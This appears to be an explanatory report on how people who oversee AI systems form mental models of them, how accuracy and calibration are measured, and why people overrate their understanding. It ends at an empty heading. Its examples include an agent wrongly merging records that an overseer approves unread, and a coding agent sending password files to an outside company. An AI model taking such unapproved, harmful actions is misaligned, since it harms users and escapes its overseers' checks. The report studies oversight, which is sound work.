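# How overseers' mental models of AI systems form and mislead them

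## What a mental model of an AI system is

A person who supervises an AI system usually sees only a small part of what it does and judges the rest from an internal picture of the system, which psychologists call a mental model. An AI agent, for example, carries out a task through many actions, such as running code or sending messages. Suppose a company has an agent remove duplicate records from a customer database overnight, and by morning the log lists a thousand actions. The employee in charge opens ten of them, finds that each merged two records that clearly belonged to the same customer, and approves the other 990 unread.

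The employee couldn't tell from ten entries what the other 990 contained, so they assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the agent merges obvious duplicates and leaves doubtful ones alone. If that assumption is correct, approving the work was a sensible way to save a morning. But if the agent also merged fathers and sons who share a name and an address, the sample happened to miss those errors and the approval left them in place.

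The employee is an overseer, someone who monitors an AI system and can accept, correct or stop what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. It divides this work among many roles. For example, an operator may check single outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases and developers watch how the system's behaviour shifts over weeks. According to the paper, people can intervene only if they have the control to act and understand enough to see that action is needed. Overseers rely on their mental model of the system for that understanding, and the model may fail to provide it.

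### From Craik to Norman

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thinking works by modelling. To judge whether a bridge will bear a train, an engineer translates the bridge into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a claim about the real structure. This avoids having to build bridges to see which ones collapse. Craik compared such a model to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that their total tracks the water level. A model in this sense has to work like the original only in the respects that matter at the moment. Craik also recognized that a model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. For the employee with the database, the model breaks down when a household has two men of the same name.

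Forty years later, in the book *Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird built a theory of reasoning on the idea. The overview *What are mental models?* explains that in this theory each model stands for one possibility, and a conclusion is valid only if it holds in every possibility that the premises allow. Reasoning gets slower and less reliable as the number of possibilities grows, and people typically go wrong by overlooking one. The employee's error would be of this type. The ten entries fit "the agent merges only obvious duplicates", but they also fit "the agent merges anything that looks alike", which the employee never considered.

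Norman's chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, also published in 1983, applied the notion to machines and separated four things that are easy to confuse. The first is the target system, *t*. The second is a conceptual model of the system, *C(t)*, which designers, teachers or scientists devise to be accurate, consistent and complete. The third is the user's mental model, *M(t)*, which is the model the person actually has in mind. The fourth is the researcher's reconstruction of that mental model, *C(M(t))*. Every experiment on mental models relies on such reconstructions, because researchers cannot observe a mental model and have to infer it from what people say and do.

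Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, argued that users build their mental model of a system from the "System Image", meaning everything about the system that they can see, including controls, displays, error messages and manuals, rather than from the designer's own understanding of it. Norman's refrigerator had controls labeled "freezer" and "fresh food", which suggested two independent thermostats. Norman suspected that there was only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism, so each control affected both compartments, and the instructions told owners to wait 24 hours for the temperature to settle. An owner who believed the labels would keep making the wrong adjustments and learn little from the results. The employee's System Image is equally incomplete. It consists of ten log entries, perhaps the agent's closing summary, and whatever the vendor promises in its documentation.

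Norman's 1983 observations of people using calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices led him to list six traits of their mental models. The models are incomplete. People have trouble "running" them, which means working out in their heads what the device would do next. They forget details, particularly of systems they have not used for a while, and they confuse similar devices. They keep up superstitious habits they know are unnecessary, and they would rather press extra buttons than think harder.

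Norman's calculator sessions show several of these traits. He asked reasonably experienced users to think aloud while solving arithmetic problems and questioned them afterwards. They pressed CLEAR several times before each new problem on every type of machine, although only one type needed clearing at all. Yet one person balked at clearing the display halfway through a problem, when the problem called for it, for fear of wiping the stored numbers as well. Norman thought the repeated pressing was fairly sensible, since one rule then worked for every calculator and took almost no extra effort.

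Those users erred towards caution, but the six traits don't guarantee that people will. An employee who approves 990 actions without reading them has adopted an equally simple rule that errs the other way. Calculators also stay the same from one year to the next, but Gaube and colleagues list "model drift", a change in an AI system's effectiveness over time, among the particular difficulties of overseeing AI. Even an accurate mental model can therefore go out of date through no fault of the overseer.

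### Functional and structural models

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, distinguish two main kinds of mental model. A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model covers how and why it works internally. For their experiment, they built an internet radio station that picked songs to suit the listener. They gave all 62 participants functional knowledge by telling them that the station would look for music by similar artists. They also gave half of the participants structural knowledge by explaining that the software decided whether two artists were similar by weighing the words people use to describe them.

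A functional model is normally enough for routine use, but a person who knows only how to operate a computer has no idea where to start when it will not switch on. Structural models are also harder to acquire. UC Irvine's course notes *Mental models* warn that people rarely pick them up from using a system, and people tend to overestimate how much of one they have.

The National Academies report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* uses the term more narrowly, for knowledge of how a system works. It counts a memorised series of commands, or a knack for choosing between methods, as simpler forms of knowledge. By that standard the employee hardly has a mental model, because they know that the agent merges duplicates but not how. The wider usage suits the study of oversight better, because people often approve or reject outputs based on functional knowledge. In the report's account,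 a mental model lets people work through trial inputs in their heads before acting, and functional knowledge allows this too. The employee could have predicted, rightly or wrongly, what the agent would do with two customers of the same name without touching the database.

### Language models, assistants and agents

A structural model of today's systems starts with the language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model until its predictions fit an enormous body of text, so nobody writes the rules behind the computation. Further training favours the kinds of answer that the developers want. A chat assistant is a language model that people use through a message window,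 with training that makes its output read as one side of a conversation. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. When the model's output contains a command, software runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task ends.

The same request to an AI system can produce different results on different runs, so one good result is weaker evidence than it would be with a calculator. Even the developers cannot predict from the system's numbers what it will do in a new case. Norman's *C(t)*, the accurate and complete account for checking a user's picture of a system, does not exist in full for these systems. Norman already doubted in 1986 whether designers could give users one coherent conceptual model of a general-purpose system, and he was writing about operating systems and programming languages.

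AI systems can also perform at a superhuman level on some tasks and fail in brittle ways on others. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) call this "jagged intelligence" in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*. They argue that people misread such systems because they apply mental models that don't fit, carried over from human colleagues and from older machines that behave the same way every time.

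### Analogical and anthropomorphic models

Both of those borrowed pictures have a counterpart in the research literature. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to draw out people's mental models of AI systems. They found that the categories "functional" and "structural" no longer covered what researchers were looking for. Some studies assumed analogical models, in which people liken a system to something familiar, and others assumed anthropomorphic models, in which they see it as a kind of person. These categories describe what the studies' methods assumed, so they do not show how common each kind of model is among overseers.

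An analogy can lead to practical mistakes. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a workshop that year, give the example of a programmer using a coding agent. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list files that the version-control program Git should ignore, and the listed files often contain passwords. A programmer who wrongly assumes that the agent also ignores these files may let it send the passwords to an outside company.

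*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports several experiments on anthropomorphic mental models, examining how people react to a system they see as autonomous or sentient. It argues that more and more people see web-browsing agents and companion chatbots this way.

One person can hold several mental models of the same system. With the database agent, each kind of mental model leads the overseer to expect something different, and each has its own weakness.

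| Kind | The overseer's picture | What the overseer then expects | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | It merges records that match | The unread merges are as good as the ten | Matching records that belong to two people |
| Structural | A language model reads records as text and issues merge commands | More errors where the text lacks the deciding detail | Computations that even the developers cannot trace |
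| Analogical | It works like a spreadsheet's "remove duplicates" button | Identical pairs get identical treatment | Results that vary from run to run |
| Anthropomorphic | It is like a careful junior clerk | It will ask when a case is doubtful | Doubtful merges that it makes without a query |

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy also found that some of the studies test how well people understand one particular system, while others collect lay theories about a whole class of systems. A survey of public beliefs about "AI" is therefore weak evidence of what trained operators expect from the particular tool they use.

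### Trust, reliance and situation awareness

A mental model of an AI system is a person's lasting picture of the system, which they use to predict what it would do, including in cases that have not come up. It is easy to confuse with trust, reliance and situation awareness. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to count on the system. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting its output. Situation awareness is an understanding of what is happening now and where it is heading.

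Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that marks suspect regions in head scans and gives the probability of a bleed. Two radiologists who oversee it might both rate its trustworthiness eight out of ten and accept nine readings in ten, so neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of accepted readings would show a difference between them. But one expects the tool to miss faint bleeds, and so rereads some of the scans it passed as clear. The other expects false alarms, because calcium deposits also look bright on a scan, and rereads some of the scans it flagged. If the tool's real weakness is faint bleeds, only the first radiologist has a chance of catching the ones it misses.

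An overseer can also have situation awareness without an accurate mental model, or the reverse. Gaube and colleagues treat situation awareness as a condition for handover, in which a human takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The database employee might know the agent's habits perfectly and still not notice that it had moved from a test copy to the live records. Another employee might follow every step on the screen but wrongly predict what the agent will do next.

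Neither a person's attitude toward an AI system nor how often they accept its output reveals their mental model of it, so researchers need other ways to study that model. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues favoured asking people to predict a system's decisions and interviewing them afterwards.

### What EU law requires

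Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and scoring credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must be designed and supplied so that overseers can understand their relevant capacities and limitations and monitor them for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system.

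"Capacities and limitations" mostly describes a functional model. An overseer could meet that standard by knowing that a tool misses faint bleeds, without knowing why. The article also qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much understanding a given job needs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries with similar but less specific rules.

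Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the obligations take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. An agent that tidies a customer database would normally fall outside both groups.

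Technical standards are also late. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to have complied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest are still being developed. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for deciding when an overseer understands a system well enough.

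## How the accuracy of a mental model is measured

There is no standard test of whether an overseer understands a system, so anyone who wants to know has to borrow the tests that psychologists and computer scientists use in experiments. These tests detect two kinds of error, since an overseer can be wrong about the system or about how well they understand it.

Suppose the company with the database agent shows some of its staff 20 pairs of customer records and asks them to predict which pairs the agent will merge. A newcomer gets 11 right, barely better than chance, but said beforehand that they were mostly guessing. Because they know they understand the agent poorly, they will probably read more of the log or ask for help. An experienced reviewer expects to get 10 right and gets 18. This reviewer understands the agent better than they realise, and will waste time rereading merges that were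 fine. The employee who approved 990 merges unread expects to get 18 right and gets 11. This employee understands the agent poorly and doesn't know it, which is the dangerous combination because nothing prompts them to check.

### Predicting what the system will do

The most direct test of a person's mental model of a system is to have them predict the system's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described a task called forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict what the system will output, "regardless of the true output". Researchers can leave out the explanation to test only what the person already believes.

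The quoted condition matters because a person can predict most of a system's outputs without knowing anything about the system. For example, if a diagnostic tool is right 90% of the time, a doctor who knows nothing about the tool but always gives the correct diagnosis would predict 90% of its outputs and fail to predict any of its mistakes.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to rule this out. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and used two small neural networks. One network labelled film review excerpts as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then put them away and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then reviewed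 the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measured what the explanations added, although a second look at the examples may also have helped.

The network was wrong on half of the test inputs, so a student who always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. Before seeing any explanations, the students averaged about 70%. Some of them found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, so the score partly reflects memory.

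Counterfactual simulation tests whether people can tell how changes to the input would affect the system's output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, people had to say what would need to change for the system to give a particular output. Hase and Bansal instead edited the input themselves and asked students to predict the new output, and later work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term in their sense. In one item, the network had labelled the review excerpt "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Students had to predict whether the label would change when "pretty much sucks" became "mostly just bothers" and "has" became "looks". The label stayed positive. Before seeing explanations, students averaged about 63% accuracy, lower than in the forward test.

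This kind of question shows whether a person knows which features of the input matter to the system. A reviewer who correctly predicts that the agent will merge two records for J. Smith at the same address might still not know whether it would do so if the dates of birth differed. However, someone has to choose the changes, and the resulting inputs can be unrealistic. Hase and Bansal admit that some of their edited film reviews are unlike any real review.

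The choice of changes also strongly affects the score. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. When the new question differed only in a quantifier, such as "some birds" in place of "all birds", the volunteers were right 82% of the time without any explanation. When the new question overturned an assumption in the original, they were right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Many did well on the easy questions by assuming that the answer would stay the same. A single "simulation accuracy" figure is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the questions.

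Researchers also have to decide how to handle cases where a person cannot predict what the system will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) has people judge whether the system's explanation logically implies an answer to the new question, and excludes the question if it does not. The score is the share of the remaining predictions that match the system's output. Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every input, because letting people skip inputs favours explanations that cover only a few cases. Their rule seems better for oversight, since an agent will act whether or not its overseer has formed an expectation.

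Because human participants are slow and expensive, some studies use another language model to make the predictions instead. In Hong and Roth's study, the substitute model agreed with the human volunteers only about 60% of the time, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such models can predict without using the explanation. The models' scores are therefore poor evidence of what a person would have understood.

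### Calibration error and AUC

Prediction accuracy shows how wrong someone is about the system. Researchers also ask how sure the person is of each prediction and compare this confidence with the results to find out whether the person knows how wrong they are.

Suppose an overseer makes 20 predictions. They are 90% sure of ten, and six of those turn out right. They are 60% sure of the other ten, and five turn out right.

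The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain that it sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. Larger groups count for more:

Calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (predictions in the group ÷ all predictions) × |share right − average confidence|

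For this overseer, that gives:

(10 ÷ 20) × |0.60 − 0.90| + (10 ÷ 20) × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20

The overseer's confidence is, on average, 20 percentage points away from their success rate. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so an overseer who was underconfident by 20 points would get the same score. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) points out that the result can also depend on how the predictions are grouped. If nine of the 60% predictions had been right, the overseer would have been overconfident by 30 points in one group and underconfident by 30 points in the other, for an error of 0.30. If all 20 predictions were then put in one group, the average confidence and the success rate would both be 75%, and the error would be zero.

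AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures discrimination, which is whether the overseer was surer of the right predictions than of the wrong ones. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The overseer made 11 right predictions and nine wrong ones, which can be paired in 99 ways:

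- In 30 pairs (6 × 5), the right prediction had the higher confidence.
- In 49 pairs (6 × 4 + 5 × 5), the two were tied.
- In 20 pairs (5 × 4), the wrong prediction had the higher confidence.

With ties counting as half, the AUC is (30 + 24.5) ÷ 99, or about 0.55. Random guessing would give 0.5, so this overseer's certainty is almost useless for deciding which outputs to check.

The same 11 right predictions out of 20 can produce very different scores, depending on the confidence that goes with them:

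| How sure the overseer was | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten (6 right), 60% on ten (5 right) | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 60% on the same first ten, 50% on the other ten | 0 | 0.55 |
| 55% on all 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100% on the 11 right, 80% on the 9 wrong | 0.36 | 1 |

An overseer who says "55%" every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which predictions will fail. If another is 100% sure when right and 80% sure when wrong, they are badly overconfident, but their lower confidence identifies every error. Everyone in the table got 11 predictions right, so neither calibration nor the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones measures how well a person predicts the system.

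In practice, as in theory, calibration error can fall without AUC improving. Steyvers and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence in its own answers. When they trained it on confidence levels that matched its actual accuracy, instead of on how consistently it gave the same answer, calibration error was 0.27 lower and AUC was practically unchanged. Similarly, telling overseers that they are usually 20 points too confident might fix their calibration, but it wouldn't show them where to look for errors.

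According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), scores like AUC depend heavily on how good someone is at the task itself, so a difference between two people's scores may only reflect a difference in skill. Researchers partly correct for this with meta-d′, the level of skill that an ideal observer would have needed to produce the person's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual skill shows how much of what they knew went into their confidence.

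A test for certifying individual overseers on these measures would also need many more than twenty predictions. If one more of the 90% predictions had come true, this overseer's calibration error would have dropped from 0.20 to 0.15 and the AUC would have risen from 0.55 to 0.60.

### Interviews, drawings and questionnaires

Wrong predictions don't show what a person misunderstood about a system. *How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020) gives the example of a tool that predicts diabetes partly from the time of day, because meals affect blood sugar. A user might predict its outputs badly because they don't know it uses the time, because they think it uses something it ignores, or because they have the right factors but connect them wrongly. Schrills and Franke propose having people watch a mock AI with known rules and then choose those rules from a list. This would locate the mistake,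 but it only works if the researcher knows the system's rules, which excludes language models.

Researchers can also ask people to describe their mental model, which is called elicitation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) compares about ten ways to do this. Interviews let the researcher follow up vague answers and can uncover beliefs that nobody thought to test, but they depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and the transcripts take a long time to analyse. Asking people to draw a diagram of the system can give a thorough picture of their model, including how they think the parts affect one another, but this is also slow. Questionnaires are quicker but cover only what their designers thought to ask. Prediction tasks are also quick, and Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people for their confidence and reasons with each prediction. The researcher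 must also be able to justify the choice of test cases.

A researcher can score an interview or a diagram by breaking it into single statements and counting how many also appear in an expert's account. This works for a car's cruise control, Hoffman and colleagues' example, but not for a language model, which no expert can fully explain.

Different methods can also give different results for the same person. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and they advise using more than one method. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues argue that results are hard to compare across studies because each method is based on a different assumption about what a mental model is. The review of 88 studies in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* found that the type of system and the habits of a research community influenced the choice of method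 more than theory did.

The easiest method is to ask people how well they understand a system, but their answers don't measure how accurate their mental model is. Hoffman and colleagues offer a rating scale with items such as "I understand this explanation", which they say measures satisfaction, the degree to which users *feel* they understand. People rate their understanding by consulting the same mental model that is in doubt, so they don't notice what it is missing. The database employee, who had seen ten perfect merges, would have rated their own understanding highly.

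Hase and Bansal tested whether such ratings track people's ability to predict a network's output. Students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network "thought what it did", then predicted its output on an edited input. The researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with an estimated change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest link is therefore possible, and the students were rating explanations rather than their overall grasp of the network, but the result doesn't support treating a high rating as proof of understanding. A self-rating becomes useful when compared with a test score, because the gap between them shows how far people misjudge their own understanding.

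### Inferring beliefs with item response theory

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found a way to study people's beliefs about an AI system's ability without asking them to describe those beliefs. They adapted item response theory, which educational researchers use to separate how able a student is from how hard the questions were. In its basic form, the score *x* of person *i* on problem set *j* depends on the person's ability *a* minus the difficulty *d* of the set:

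*x(i, j) = f(a(i) − d(j))*

The function *f* turns the difference into a number of correct answers, with some randomness. Given enough scores, a computer can estimate the abilities and difficulties that best explain them. Kelly and colleagues applied this calculation to the scores that people *expected* an AI system to get. The results estimate how capable each person thinks the system is and how hard they think each set is for it.

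In January 2023 researchers had 203 US crowd workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an "AI system". The AI scores came from language models of the time, chosen to do about as well as the human counterparts on each topic. Two-thirds of the participants learned the real scores after each set.

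Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who got feedback adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

The researchers then compared two versions of the theory. In one, participants credited the AI with a single general ability, and in the other, with a separate ability for each topic. The second version better predicted estimates that the researchers had held back, so participants did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real patterns were nearly identical. When the weaker AI systems disappointed them in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for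 every topic, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating the AI.

The size of the overestimate may not apply to trained overseers using today's systems, because the study asked crowd workers to judge trivia scores and its systems were far less capable. The method also tests only predictions of total scores. Someone could correctly expect an AI to get nine of 12 questions right without knowing which three it would miss.

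### Whether it is enough to know when to intervene

A fair objection to prediction tests is that they set too high a standard, since an overseer only needs to know when to step in. Nobody can predict a writing assistant's output word for word, and a radiologist can check a tool's reading without having guessed it first. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 study that points the same way, in which operators of a simulated industrial process could perform well even though their understanding of it was limited and sometimes wrong.

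Ordinary forward simulation, which tests whether people can predict a system's outputs, can miss whether they recognize its errors. A doctor who predicts 90% of a tool's outputs but misses all of its mistakes would pass the test and be useless as an overseer. A more relevant test would show people a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and ask how likely each one is to be correct. AUC would then measure how well their ratings separate the correct outputs from the errors. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) applies both AUC and calibration error to people's confidence in a language model's answers.

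But this test only covers outputs that the overseer looks at in time. The database employee had 990 unopened merges and had to predict where the agent was likely to go wrong to choose which ones to open. With the coding agent that reads files listed in .gitignore, the passwords may have left the company before there is anything to review, so the programmer has to foresee what the agent will do to know that they should intervene. Kelly and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bansal and others, which found that an accurate AI can make a team perform worse if people cannot predict its behaviour.

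An overseer has to predict which kinds of case the system will handle badly and what irreversible actions it might take, but not its exact outputs. Counterfactual questions about such cases test this ability better than questions about a random sample of routine cases. Studies have to measure separately how much this knowledge helps people step in at the right moment. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), for example, participants watched a video about an AI writing assistant and completed a survey of their understanding before using the assistant to write a cover letter.

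## Why people overrate their understanding of how things work

The employee who approved 990 merges without reading them would have said they understood the agent well. People make the same mistake about far simpler machines. Someone who has used zippers all their life may feel sure they know how one works, then be unable to explain it beyond a sentence or two. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do.

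### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study, explains their procedure. They first taught participants to rate how well they understood a device from 1 to 7. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, adds that the training used a crossbow and showed what someone with a low (1), middling (4) or high (7) understanding could explain. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper.

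For four of these items, participants wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again on the same scale. They consistently rated themselves lower after trying to explain an item.

With this method, researchers don't have to judge how good an explanation is, because participants themselves take back part of what they claimed. But researchers assume that explaining is what changed participants' minds, and later experiments have cast doubt on that.

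The drop can be modest. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran a version without the crossbow training, using 240 online participants and six devices, including a quartz watch and a piano key. The average rating for the device each person explained fell from 3.99 to 3.60, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect by psychology's usual conventions.

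Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop in people's ratings of their own knowledge for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Meyers's (2024) doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion*, confirmed the result for procedures but found that people did overrate their understanding of familiar film plots. If this pattern carries over to AI systems, overseers should judge fairly well whether they can operate a system, which is a procedure, but less well whether they know how it reaches its outputs. They would then overrate their structural model more than their functional one.

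### Proposed causes

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four reasons people overrate their understanding of how things work. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) later used two of them, that people overrate their memory and that they confuse names with mechanisms, to predict how people would misjudge AI systems.

People overrate their understanding partly because they overestimate how much they remember of what they have seen. Someone holding a zipper can look at the slider and work out what it does to the teeth. They mistake this for remembering how the zipper works, and notice the mistake only when they have to explain it from memory.

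People also confuse knowing the names of parts with knowing the mechanism. Most complex systems have parts within parts, and someone who can name and describe the top layer tends to assume they understand the whole. The database employee could say the agent consists of a language model, a set of tools and a log, but couldn't use those labels to explain why it merged two particular records.

Explanations also have no obvious end. A person who tries to recall the capital of Australia either has an answer or doesn't, but it is hard to say when an explanation of how a speedometer works is complete. And although people recall facts and follow procedures every day, they seldom have to explain a complex mechanism, so they seldom find out that they can't.

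*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) adds another explanation, which is that people may answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. When a researcher asks people how well they understand how a speaker works, they may answer the question about buttons. In this report's terms, they would then be rating their functional model when the question was about their structural one.

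The "community of knowledge" hypothesis holds that people don't separate what they know from what others know. Wilson describes an experiment in which people rated their understanding of made-up phenomena higher after reading that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easy to get. An overseer might similarly feel that they understand an AI system because they assume its developers do. With language models, that feeling has little basis, since the developers can't trace most of the computation either.

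Meyers and colleagues also mention social pressure. In earlier research, people overestimated their knowledge of inflation more than their knowledge of the stock market, and they considered inflation more desirable to know about. Someone whose job is to supervise a system has an obvious reason to believe they understand it.

These causes can all operate at once, and the experiments don't establish how much each contributes. Wilson and Marsh asked participants to judge how complete their own explanations were, and also counted the causal links in them. Both measures helped predict how far participants' ratings of their understanding fell after they tried to explain.

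### General overconfidence and the Dunning-Kruger effect

The illusion resembles general overconfidence, a tendency to overrate oneself across many kinds of task. Rozenblit and Keil thought the two were separate, because people who overrated their grasp of mechanisms judged their knowledge of facts and procedures much more accurately.

Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found some evidence that the illusion of explanatory depth is distinct from general overconfidence. In three studies with 607 participants, they manipulated or measured how powerful people felt. Feeling powerful made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion. If the two were the same bias, power should have affected both to a similar degree.

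The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people who are bad at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it. Chromik and colleagues distinguish it from the illusion of explanatory depth, which affects almost everyone, not just people with little competence. A database administrator with 20 years' experience of spotting duplicates might judge their own skill accurately and still overestimate how well they understand the way an AI agent spots them.

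*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that the illusion of understanding may contribute to the Dunning-Kruger effect. Part of that effect is a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. Many of the people with the lowest scores on a test had bad luck that day, so their self-estimates would look too high even if they knew their usual ability exactly.

Wilson notes that some researchers have proposed regression to the mean as an explanation for the illusion, since people who happen to give an extreme first rating tend to give a more average one the second time. But this would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it can't by itself explain why a whole group's average falls.

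### When explaining a zipper lowers ratings for snow

Experiments by Meyers and colleagues made the distinction between the illusion of explanatory depth and general overconfidence look less secure. Researchers had normally asked people to re-rate their understanding of only the thing they had explained. When Meyers and colleagues had people re-rate every item, those who had tried to explain a zipper also lowered their rating for helicopters.

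The second experiment checked whether this happened only because people were answering the same question twice. A control group typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The instructions also defined "understanding" as being able to state how each step causes the next, in case explaining had merely taught people what the question meant. The third experiment used a wider mix of items: zippers, speedometers, snow, earthquakes, trade with China, and the effect of legal immigration on the US job market.

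| Items | Drop for the item people explained | Drop for items they did not explain | Drop in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | No control group |
| Six devices, clearer instructions | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Devices, natural events and policies | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Each figure is the fall in the average rating on the 7-point scale. In the second experiment, ratings fell about half as much among people who had only copied a text, so studies without a control group have probably overstated the effect of explaining. Results also varied a good deal around the averages. In the third experiment, people who explained how snow forms became more confident about snow and less confident about everything else.

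The usual account, that explaining a thing reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of it, is at best incomplete, because failing to explain a zipper reveals nothing about one's knowledge of snow. Meyers and colleagues consider two alternatives. People may have a separate illusion of understanding about each mechanism, but one failure may make them doubt their understanding of the others. Or they may have no special illusion about mechanisms, only a general overconfidence that any failure can reduce.

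The alternative explanations make different predictions about procedures, which should be immune to the illusion only if it is more than general overconfidence. In the thesis, Meyers found that people did not lower their ratings for common procedures after explaining them, which counts against general overconfidence as the full explanation. But when Meyers added procedures to the design of the earlier experiments, the illusion disappeared altogether, so it seems to depend partly on what else people are rating at the time.

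Meyers concludes that explaining something makes people notice the gaps in their knowledge of it and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. To test this, Meyers had ChatGPT score the quality of people's explanations. The more someone's first rating of their understanding of an item had exceeded the quality of their explanation, the further that rating fell. Their ratings of other items also fell, but that fall had no such link to the quality of any explanation.

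Wilson objects that participants in the 2023 experiments re-rated all six items on a single page, which invited them to compare the items. But in Wilson's own experiment, people explained six devices and rated another six without explaining them, and their ratings fell for both sets, more so for the unexplained devices. When people in a further experiment returned after a week, the illusion was still at least partly in place, and a second round of explaining lowered ratings by more than the first.

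An overseer who notices a particular gap in their knowledge of the agent could use it to decide which merges to inspect, while feeling less sure of everything could at most improve their calibration.

### Loan predictions with explanations attached

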